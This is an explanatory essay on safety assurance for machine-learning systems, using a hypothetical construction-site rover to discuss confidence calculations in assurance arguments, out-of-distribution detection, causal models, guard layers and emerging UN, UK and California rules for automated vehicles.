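An engineer could check the collision rate more easily than the confidence score. A rate of 0.035 collisions an hour means about one collision every 29 hours, and staged encounters with mannequins would soon show whether the true rate is three times higher. It is much less clear what observation would show that 0.8 is the wrong confidence in "the training data are suitable".

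In a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in an argument. Five used Bayesian networks, one used a weighted average, and six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, which keep disbelief separate from lack of knowledge. The proposers usually supported their techniques with a single example in which the result looked plausible. Graydon and Holloway list an empirical assessment for only two of the twelve.

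Graydon and Holloway first reproduced the published example where they could. They then looked for a variation, with similar inputs and the same rules, that gave an implausible result, and found at least one for nine of the twelve techniques. A single counterexample shows that a plausible example is poor evidence for a technique, though not that the technique is usually wrong. They argue that supporters now need controlled experiments or historical studies. They also worry that a precise-looking calculation could lead decision-makers to trust "superficially plausible nonsense".

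Suppose the rover's engineers take a weighted average of their confidence in two claims. They have full confidence that the planner avoids every reported person, but no confidence that the detector reports people. With equal weights, the average is 0.5, although the claim that the rover avoids people has no support.

One of the nine techniques, proposed earlier by Denney, Pai and Habli, used such averages. Denney and Pai later wrote with Asaadi that methods based on the structure of an argument are hard to validate because they rely on subjective data. Their assurance measure describes the aircraft instead, and they could check it against the aircraft's true position in the simulator.

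### The replies

One reply is to restrict the kind of argument, as the Assurance 2.0 approach does. Its subclaims should ideally entail the parent claim, so that no doubt remains about the reasoning step itself. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the approach, confidence in the parent claim is then the product of the confidence in each subclaim, provided the subclaims are independent. The manifesto also states that Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for all the methods they examined, but they found them for nine of the twelve.

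The product would handle the example of the planner and the detector correctly, since 1 × 0 = 0, but it can be low simply because a case has many claims. If an argument rests on 100 independent claims and the engineers are 99 percent sure of each, the product is only 0.37. Dividing the same evidence among fewer claims could raise the product without making the rover any safer.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, answer Graydon and Holloway directly. Their method treats subclaims differently depending on how independent and diverse they are, and it uses Fréchet bounds, which limit a combined probability when nobody knows how its parts depend on each other. For two claims with confidence a and b, the confidence that both are true lies between

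a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b.

Bloomfield and Rushby state that the counterexamples do not affect the method. This removes one objection, but it does not supply the experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby also give the numbers a secondary role, because an Assurance 2.0 case must first pass a review of its logic and a search for defeaters. Probabilities then help people compare the cost of more confidence with its benefit. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites an earlier statement by Bloomfield and Rushby that the absolute values for higher-level claims have little significance and are only for comparison. It also reports that only one of the experts who answered its questions viewed quantitative methods positively. That expert had used Bayesian networks and found that specialists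 could give useful estimates for them.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) passes three values up the argument instead of one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. CUBICS uses values of the same kind for a detector's reliability. Separate values distinguish a claim that data have refuted, which has high disbelief, from one that has lost its evidence, which has high uncertainty. A single confidence value of 0.5 could mean either that half the tests failed or that nobody has tested the claim.

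In the paper's test, confidence in the top-level claim falls as confidence in one assumption falls. However, the case the paper labels "full uncertainty" has a disbelief of 1 and an uncertainty of 0, so it shows what happens when people are sure the assumption is false. With the rover, people more often don't know whether the assumption holds. The technique belongs to the same family as half of those Graydon and Holloway examined, so it needs the same kind of testing.

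NCC Group (2024), in slides for a panel on assurance, describes a conservative "sum of doubts" and says that such figures are for exploring trade-offs, while people make the final judgment. Subtracting the sum of the doubts about each claim from 1 gives the lowest possible confidence that all the claims are true, known as the lower Fréchet bound. Suppose the rover's engineers assign a doubt of 0.05 to the claim about the detector, 0.02 to the oracle claim and 0.01 to the brake claim. Confidence that all three are true is at least 0.92. Halving the doubt about the detector would raise this bound to 0.945, while halving the doubt about the brakes would raise it only to 0.925. The engineers can use this comparison to decide what to test next without telling the site manager that the rover is 92 percent safe.

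## What about conditions nobody foresaw?

The trace from dust to the safety claim exists because an engineer put dust into the goal model. A condition that nobody named has no obstacle, resolution goal or monitor, so the rover has no planned response to it.

Suppose a night of rain leaves a puddle across the haul road. The water reflects a gray sky, so in the camera image it looks much like the gravel around it. The detector finds no person or vehicle there, so the planner treats the puddle as open ground. The water covers slick clay. The rover drives in at 2 metres per second, and a worker steps out 2.5 metres ahead. On ordinary ground the rover would stop in 2 metres. The clay cuts its deceleration to a quarter, so it needs 5 metres and hits her at about 1.6 metres per second.

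The detector detected the worker, the planner triggered the brakes, and the brakes worked. The oracle had correctly predicted "little impact". The goal on braking power would fail when the friction reading dropped, after the rover was already on the clay. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this a system failure, in which components that each meet their requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated.

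A formally complete list of obstacles would not have prevented it, because such a list is complete only relative to what the engineers wrote down about the site. They all knew that wet clay is slippery, but none of them had connected that fact to the rover's stopping distance.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs unlike a component's training data, so it can flag a condition that nobody has described. The behavior oracle cannot be relied on to do this because it is trained on chosen conditions, such as dust.

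One common technique uses features, the numbers that a neural network calculates from an image on the way to its answer. Engineers record the features z of many training images and calculate their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together. For each new image, software then calculates the Mahalanobis distance,

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If contrast averages 0.5 in the training images with a standard deviation of 0.1, an image with a contrast of 0.1 has a distance of 4. Engineers choose a threshold, perhaps one that 99 percent of familiar images stay below, and the software flags any image above it.

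*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) surveys dozens of such techniques and sorts them into filters and wrappers. A filter is part of the network itself and may, for example, use the network's confidence in its output. It needs little extra computation, but networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. A wrapper is a second algorithm around the network, so its assessment is more independent.

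The survey gives OOD detection a role at each stage of the safety argument:

- Specification: Engineers define the ODD and set a measurable requirement for the OOD detector, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a stated detection rate.
- Data management: They use OOD techniques to look for gaps and stray items in the training data, in support of the claim that the data cover the ODD.
- Training and verification: They look for regions inside the ODD where the network is unreliable. The results can count toward the decision to release the system.
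- Operation: The OOD detector flags single unfamiliar inputs and gradual shifts. An alarm can trigger a fallback, retraining or a revision of the safety case.

In the rover's assurance case, run-time out-of-distribution (OOD) detection belongs next to the assumption that the April images represent the working conditions. An alarm is a reason to doubt that assumption. This doubt leaves the claim about the detector unsupported but doesn't show that the claim is false.

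### Unfamiliar and unsafe are different things

An alarm shows that an image is unusual, but the site crew wants to know whether the rover will hit someone. Hodge and colleagues criticize researchers who treat unusual inputs and danger as the same thing. The table shows how one can occur without the other on the rover.

| | Detector finds everyone | Detector misses someone |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unfamiliar | Blue tarpaulins hang from the scaffolding, and the rover halts for nothing | Flicker from new floodlights darkens the image, and the rover halts in time |
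| Not flagged | An ordinary clear morning | A worker in a gray jacket kneels among gray pipes |

Needless halts can be frequent. If the threshold flags 1 percent of familiar images and the camera takes ten images a second, the rover gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images through.

The lower right case is more dangerous. According to Hodge and colleagues, an algorithm that compares features may fail to distinguish two things that differ greatly in meaning but share texture or shape. They call this the feature gap. The puddle is an example, because it means a loss of grip but looks like gravel. The survey also reports that CLIP, a model trained on images and text, achieved over 90 percent accuracy in recognizing unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones. However, CLIP was given the names of the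 unfamiliar classes, so somebody had already thought of them.

Some errors occur on familiar inputs. The survey gives the example of a traffic sign that the network failed to learn even though it appears in the training images. Similarly, the rover's training set might contain plenty of crouching workers whom the detector still tends to miss. Their images are close to the training data, so a distance measure will not flag them. Engineers can build a wrapper that recognizes such errors, but they need examples first.

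An OOD detector's performance is also hard to measure. Hodge and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on which unfamiliar samples the testers choose. If the rover's engineers test with snow, flicker and colored smoke, they learn the detection rate only for those conditions. They could ask someone outside the project to collect the test images in secret, which would at least keep the engineers from tuning the threshold to their own ideas of what is strange.

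Even a perfect score on such a test would be of little help with the puddle, because the detector handled its own task correctly and the failure arose in the rest of the rover. The survey finds that most OOD research examines how unfamiliar data affects the learned component, not the system around it.

### Why the argument stays uncertain

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses "assurance uncertainty" to mean a lack of knowledge about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. It has three sources: an environment too complex to model fully, imperfect observations of it, and a technical system whose own models may be wrong. All three contribute to the puddle accident. Nobody listed submerged clay among the site conditions, the reflection hides the clay from the camera, and the planner treats any area where the detector reports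 nothing as drivable.

The planner's assumption is an example of what Burton and Herd call the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. The site manager intended the rover to get around without hurting anyone, but the engineers specified a machine that keeps its distance from reported people. A human driver would probably slow down for standing water without being told to, but when a machine makes the decision, someone has to think of that instruction and write it down.

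An argument can be weak in its context, its evidence or its inferences, and Burton and Herd examine each separately. More testing mainly improves the evidence. If the assurance case assumes normal grip on the haul road, or omits grip, testing on another 10,000 images of people on dry gravel won't fix that problem.

They also use the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. They think assurance should allow decisions under risk and avoid decisions under uncertainty. An unforeseen condition is worse than either, because its outcome is not among those people know to be possible.

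Burton and Herd cite a convincing assurance case for a learned function, but that function was simple, and its developers could determine the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty. The rover's detector is more complex, and its developers lack that certainty.

### Looking for gaps with a causal model

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) recommend causal models of the system and its environment. They argue that these models allow more rigorous statements about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent.

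A structural causal model gives each variable an equation that calculates it from its direct causes, usually with a term for chance. Part of a model for the rover, without the chance terms, could be:

- grip = f₁(surface material, water, tires)
- deceleration = f₂(grip, slope, brakes)
- stopping distance = f₃(speed, reaction time, deceleration)

An engineer can go through the variables and check which requirement, claim or monitor covers the bad values of each one. The braking tests cover "brakes", but nothing covers "water". The engineer can find this gap without having to imagine a puddle, and the equations show how water affects the stopping distance.

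An earlier paper, *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022), uses almost the same case, a reduced coefficient of friction, as its detailed example. It also discusses how the causal relations lead to requirements for collecting data on the road and in simulation. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) likewise start from what experts already know and derive requirements for a learned model and its data. They demonstrate this on an industrial fault detector.

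A causal model can also answer questions that a purely predictive model may get wrong. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains that predicting what is likely to happen differs from working out what would happen if someone changed the conditions. Suppose the rover has a near miss on 1 percent of trips in clear air and 5 percent of trips in dust when workers are on the road. The foreman clears the workers off the road on 90 percent of dusty days, and there are no near misses on those days. If the rover makes the same number of trips each day, the site log shows near misses on 0.5 percent of dusty trips, and an engineer relying on a model trained only on weather and near misses would conclude that dust makes the rover safer. An engineer whose causal model includes the foreman's decision can set that variable to "workers stay" and get the correct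 answer of 5 percent, which is the rate to expect on dusty trips when the foreman is on leave and nobody clears the road.

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026), from the same research group at the University of York, proposes a way to do this. It combines logical constraints, probabilities and causal dependencies in one model that a program can check. The model describes the conditions under which the system can operate safely, including those in the environment, the context and the system itself. Engineers are meant to use it to trace hazards, pass requirements down to components and tighten safety constraints when the context changes.

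The paper illustrates the method with examples from autonomous driving, mainly of analyzing hazards and deriving safety requirements. These show how engineers can use such a model to get from a hazard to a requirement, but are not evidence that engineers find more hazards with it than with STPA or obstacle analysis. Zou and colleagues also present the method as independent of any domain, which examples from driving cannot establish.

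A shared model would help tracing in another way. Zou points out that the perception software, the planner, the simulator, the run-time monitors and the safety case may all use different definitions of the operational limits. For the rover, "wet ground" could mean damp gravel in the braking tests and standing water in the goal model. With one definition for both, an engineer would notice that no test covers standing water.

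The causal model has the same limit as the obstacle list. If the puddle covers an open trench, the rover will fall in, but none of the equations above includes a variable for whether there is ground under the water. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will remain because the system and its surroundings are complex. They therefore call for engineers to repeat and revise the assurance work, and to be open about how strong its claims are.

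### Learned world models

In AI research, "world model" usually means a network that has learned to predict what will happen next, often as the result of an action. Such a network might predict that the rover will slide, even if no engineer had thought of clay. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review that draws on 163 works, warns that accurate predictions do not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. The network also adds another learned component that may receive unfamiliar inputs.

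*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes that the world model pass predicted consequences and open questions to a separate safety filter, which accepts, changes or rejects the proposed action. When current evidence does not support an assumption, the system should look again, hand over the decision or decline to act. For the rover, this could mean that the planner needs positive evidence of firm ground before it drives anywhere. This requirement would rule out driving onto a puddle, a trench or a sheet of glass without anyone having to list those hazards.

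*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a more ambitious approach, combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that calculates a quantitative guarantee. It acknowledges that the designers' assumptions about the world may hold only part of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proposals speculative.

### Depending less on the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby start from the position that nobody understands the inside of a learned component well enough to show that it has no faults. Testing cannot make up for this. If a system runs for n hours without failure and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running another n hours without failure. A rover that has run for 500 hours without failure therefore has about an even chance of doing so for another 500. Airliners are expected to have about one critical failure in a billion hours,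 and showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years.

Engineers can claim more if they have other grounds for confidence. With 95 percent confidence that the design contains no faults, n faultless hours support a prediction of about 10n more. For conventional software, that prior confidence comes from examining the design, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for a neural network. Even this prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past. If the rover's 500 hours were all dry, they provide little evidence about how it will perform in the first week of heavy rain.

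They recommend that engineers trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with "guards", simpler systems that monitor it and step in when it misbehaves. A guard may itself use machine learning if a simpler guard monitors it, as long as the last guard in the chain is conventionally engineered. The safety argument then rests mainly on the guards and needs only weak assumptions about the learned component.

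On the rover, the layers might be the detector, a rule that stops the rover when an ultrasonic sensor measures something close ahead, a fixed speed limit, and the bumper. The speed limit helps most in the puddle. With a limit of 1 metre per second, the rover stops on the clay within 1.5 metres, and the worker is 2.5 metres away. The engineers could have chosen that limit without knowing about the clay.

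Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard often has to perceive its surroundings, which is hard to do without machine learning in many systems, such as self-driving cars. A guard that uses the same camera as the detector may then fail when the detector does. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using diverse components and several layers, among other measures, to reduce the trust placed in any one of them. The rover is a fairly easy case because it moves slowly and can stop. A bumper needs no perception, but it would not protect pedestrians from a car at highway speed.

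New layers need their own hazard analysis, just as resolution goals do. Guards that monitor only the learned component would also have missed the puddle accident, in which that component worked correctly, so at least one layer has to protect against the harm, whatever caused it.

The assurance case must also hold up to objections. Bloomfield and Rushby want it to be "indefeasible", meaning that no new information should overturn its conclusion, and they want reviewers to argue against it. Reviewers do this by writing down defeaters, which can be more general than obstacles. "The ground may not be what it appears to be" is a legitimate defeater even if the reviewer cannot name an example. The engineers must then answer it with evidence, restrict where the rover may drive, or add a layer that protects people if the doubt is justified. Nobody can prove that the reviewers thought of everything,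 so indefeasibility is a standard to work toward, and a case that meets it may no longer do so after a storm.

### Fewer surprises or less harm

The number of collisions a year from unforeseen conditions is roughly

n × p,

where n is how many such conditions the rover meets in a year and p is the chance that one of them leads to a collision. Causal models and defeaters mainly reduce n, because they help people name conditions before deployment. Guards and speed limits reduce p. A run-time OOD detector also reduces p if it raises an alarm and the rover has a safe response. If someone reviews the flagged images afterwards, it reduces n for the following year.

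Engineers can measure improvements in p much more easily than improvements in n. They can pull a mannequin into the rover's path on gravel, ice or wet clay and record how often the rover stops. The result for the bumper will hardly depend on why the other layers failed. Nobody can count the conditions that a causal model left out, so it makes sense to fix the rover's speed limit and bumper first, even though they slow every delivery.

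Engineers still have to search for conditions. The speed limit would not keep the rover out of a flooded trench, and a crew will not accept a rover that drives slowly everywhere because its engineers never worked out where it could safely go faster. Once engineers have identified a condition, they can give it its own obstacle, monitor and claim, and the rover then has to slow down only when that condition is present.

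Operating the system reveals many of the missing conditions, often before they hurt anyone. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if the systems keep running after a fault appears and some repairs are imperfect. The rover will probably slide through a puddle on an empty road several times before it does so in front of a worker. If its log records each stop that took longer than calculated, and someone reads the log every week, the engineers can add standing water to the goal model after the first slide.

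## Do safety rules require the link between design and operation?

The rover's engineers review its log every week by choice. Companies that make automated cars and trucks increasingly have to do something similar by law, because new rules require them to provide a safety case before deployment and operating data afterwards. The rules are less specific about how the data should affect the safety case. They don't cover the rover because it is not a road vehicle, but its dust problem shows what following them would and wouldn't reveal.

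### Monitoring in seconds and in weeks

"Monitoring" can refer to two different activities, and a rule that requires one does not necessarily require the other.

| | In the vehicle | Across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether the rover can continue at its present speed | Decide whether a claim about every rover of this type still has support |
| Data | Oracle category, speed, distance to objects | Missed people, counted in reviewed recordings |
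| Time available | A second or less | Days to months |
| Usual response | Slow down or halt | Retrain the detector, narrow the operational design domain (ODD) or revise the argument |

The monitor in the vehicle can halt the rover in time to protect a worker in front of it, but engineers need a fleet review to find out if the monitor's predictions are wrong. The review can also show that the detector misses people in dust, though too late to protect a worker already in front of the rover.

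### When the UN rules take effect

On 24 June 2026, members of the UN's forum on vehicle regulation voted for two matching sets of rules on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty, which covers places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, Canada and China.

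Many reports describe both as adopted, but Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft. Unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, it will count as adopted and enter into force the same day, probably at the end of January 2027. The secretary of the UN working party also expects January, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report published by CTV News. The regulation will not bind a country that objects or gives notice that it won't apply the rules from the date they enter into force.

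GTR No. 26 has no direct legal force in any country. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each party is expected to start bringing all or part of a GTR into its national rules or explain in writing why it can't. China has already published its own mandatory standard. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

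### What the UN rules ask of a manufacturer

The rules contain few fixed tests. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), Japan's representative described the draft rules as relying less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service.

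A safety management system is the set of procedures and responsibilities a company uses to find and control risks. UN News (2026) reports that it must cover the system's full life cycle and that manufacturers must have it audited. On the rover project, it would specify who reads the log and how often, and who has the authority to take the rover off the site.

The safety case has to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". In it, the manufacturer shows that it has defined safety objectives, identified and reduced the hazards, and validated the system for its intended scope. The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organization, told NHTSA that this benchmark is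 insufficient without objective criteria for measuring the comparison. An engineer who had to show that the rover's detector matched a careful person would face the same difficulty, because nobody has measured how many workers a careful person overlooks in dust.

After deployment, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, file follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year, according to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones on Mondaq. Reportable events include collisions, operation outside the ODD, emergency maneuvers, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorized modifications.

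### Which kind of monitoring do the UN rules demand?

Safety rules require some monitoring both in the vehicle and across the fleet. In the vehicle, the driving system has to manage the limits of its ODD and carry out a safe fallback, such as stopping, when it can't continue. To do this, it must monitor its own condition and its surroundings. If the rover's ODD allowed only light dust, its engineers would need something like the behavior oracle to meet such a rule. The manufacturer also has to collect and report data from across the fleet over weeks and months.

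The rover's dust problem could still go undetected under both. Suppose the dust is light enough to be within the ODD, but the detector misses a quarter of the people in the dust. The rover crosses no ODD limit, so no fallback starts. If the detector misses a worker and she steps out of the way, there is no collision, and the rover makes no emergency maneuver because it never reacted to her. None of the events in the Bennett Jones summary has occurred. The manufacturer would have to find the problem through its own reviews or through the trends in its periodic reports.

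Sidley describes the safety case as closely linked to in-service monitoring. Consumer Reports also reads the draft as recognizing that one-time documentation is not enough and that safety claims must remain valid as the software changes. The link here is between the whole safety case and operating data as a whole. None of these accounts mentions a requirement to name, for each claim, the measurement that would refute it.

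In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that identifies gaps in tracing between the requirements in Regulation No. 185 and its section on how authorities should assess them. Some requirements have no assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no requirement. In other cases the two don't correspond directly. An approval authority could therefore work through the whole assessment section and leave a requirement unchecked. The United Kingdom asks whether to align the assessment section with the requirements, simplify it or remove it.

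A guidance document will help authorities and manufacturers interpret the rules, including what evidence a requirement calls for. The working group aims to have it adopted in March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 should enter into force.

Requiring data collection is also easier than doing it well. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026) describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as conceptual and not yet operational. It presents CERTAIN, an EU-funded project that is building a monitoring and reporting system for this purpose.

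### Systems that modify themselves

Bennett Jones lists a "prohibition on self-modifying AI" among the UN requirements, but under that heading it writes only that the framework *assumes* the software will not learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time. An assumption may only mean that the rules were not written for such a system, not that manufacturers are forbidden to build one.

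The rover's cautious mode switches between speed settings that engineers chose beforehand and leaves the detector's weights unchanged, so either way it is not learning of this kind. It is less clear whether a system that adjusts many settings by itself is learning in this sense, as the underwater vehicle with ENTRUST does when it selects a new speed and set of sensors. The second phase of the UN work, whose draft proposals are due by January 2029, includes "software parameter adaptation" among its topics.

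Retraining a detector at the company and installing the new version is a separate case, because the detector does not change while the vehicle drives. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" for this kind of change, which would regulate a company's processes for data, model development, verification and operational monitoring. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to re-approve model updates, so a detector retrained on dusty images could be installed sooner. But someone inside the company would have to decide whether the new detector's test results are good enough.

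### California and Great Britain

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Its proposal from a year earlier asked manufacturers for a safety case and for reports on system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking. Hard braking is a useful addition because it can reveal a detector that finds people late, before anyone gets hurt, but it would not reveal people the detector never finds. California's older rules already covered part of the monitoring inside the vehicle by requiring manufacturers to certify that their vehicles could not drive autonomously outside their declared ODD.

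In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which is still in draft. The principles have to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government must also monitor how authorized vehicles perform against the principles and publish a report every year. This is fleet monitoring against an explicit standard, but the standard applies to automated driving in general, so the monitoring would not show which claim in one company's safety case had failed. For the vehicle itself, the Act requires a car that asks its user to take over to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

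### From the system requirement to the component

Standards and guidance cover the engineering in more detail than these laws do. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021), known as AMLAS, starts from a safety requirement on the whole system and derives requirements for the learned component. Engineers then build an argument about the training data, the training process, the verification and the deployment. In one example, a car has to stop for people at a crossing, so its detector has to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away.

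The rover's engineers could do the same. At 2 metres per second, the rover needs 1.5 seconds and 2 metres to stop. A worker walking toward it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 2.25 metres while it stops. If the detector may need five images to find her, at ten images per second, the gap closes by another 1.75 metres before braking starts. These distances add up to 6 metres, so the component requirement is to report a person in at least one of the first five images after she comes within 6 metres. Unlike an average recall score, this requirement follows from the need to avoid hitting her. The engineers can also use it to work out what to retest if the speed limit is raised or the camera is slowed down.

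ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies a similar approach to road vehicles. Engineers using it refine the safety requirements allocated to an AI system into requirements on that system and its data. It builds on ISO 21448, which describes dust as a triggering condition. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a preliminary ISO document that can later become a full standard.

This derivation assumes that the system has a separate detector. In some newer "end-to-end" driving systems, a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN group first identify the issues these systems raise and then consider whether the rules need specific requirements for them. Its paper mentions that root causes are difficult to find after an accident. Engineers could still require an end-to-end rover to stop in time, but they would have no detector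 output to which they could apply the 6-metre requirement.

### From the measurement back to the claim

UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, makes the connection in the other direction. It requires a safety case and uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to check it. Each SPI is a measured quantity that is tied to a particular safety claim and has a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the engineers have reason to believe the claim is false. The number of tools the rover delivers each day is not an SPI because no safety claim depends on it.

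Take the claim that the detector misses at most 5 percent of people within braking range. Each week, a reviewer checks 200 recorded encounters. If the true miss rate is 5 percent, the reviewer should find about 10 misses a week, with some variation. The engineers might set the threshold at 17 misses.

| True miss rate | Expected misses in 200 encounters | Chance of reaching 17 in a given week |
|---|---|---|
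| 5 percent | 10 | About 2.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 20 | About 79 percent |

If the encounters are independent, the SPI would raise a false alarm about one week in 40 and usually detect a doubling of the miss rate within a week or two. The rover would still be driving during those weeks, so the SPI cannot replace the monitor that slows it in dust. If dusty encounters are rare, they also need their own SPI, for the same reason they need their own row in a test report.

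SPIs are now part of the discussion about the UN rules. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a paper that distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as near misses. The researchers tested several measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of people driving their own cars. Headway, the distance to the vehicle ahead, separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832.

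These scores support using both measures as warnings about human driving. There is a further problem if an automated vehicle calculates headway from its own perception. The rover cannot calculate its distance to a worker its detector missed, so the indicator would look best when the detector had failed. The UN group lists "leading metric considerations" for its second phase, so it has not yet settled how manufacturers should use such indicators.

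### What outsiders can check

Consumer Reports wants manufacturers' reports to show whether a vehicle was outside its ODD, whether a relevant system failed, and how far the fleet drove. Without the distance, a count of crashes is hard to interpret. Suppose a fleet of rovers has 2 collisions in 1,000 hours of driving in April and 4 in 4,000 hours in July. The collision rate has halved. But if 3 of the July collisions happened during 200 hours of dust, the rate in dust was 15 per 1,000 hours, compared with about 0.26 in the rest of the month. A regulator would need the hours driven in each condition to notice this, which Consumer Reports does not ask for.

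Consumer Reports also warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". This is a particular risk in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly acts after deployment. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on continuous safety monitoring. It is taking comments until at least July 2027.

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, has published more about its safety case than the law requires. The top claim in its public framework is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The claims below it are that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The framework shows how Aurora divides up the argument, but it omits the evidence. It doesn't include a detector's miss rate in rain, the requirement that limits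 that rate, or the claim that would fail if the rate exceeded the limit.

Edge Case, which specializes in the safety of autonomous systems, reviewed Aurora's safety case in 2026. The two companies have a tie at board level, so the review is not the fully independent assessment that Consumer Reports asks for. A reviewer with full access could test the link directly by choosing one claim about perception, asking which live measurement could refute it, and checking what Aurora did the last time that measurement crossed its threshold.
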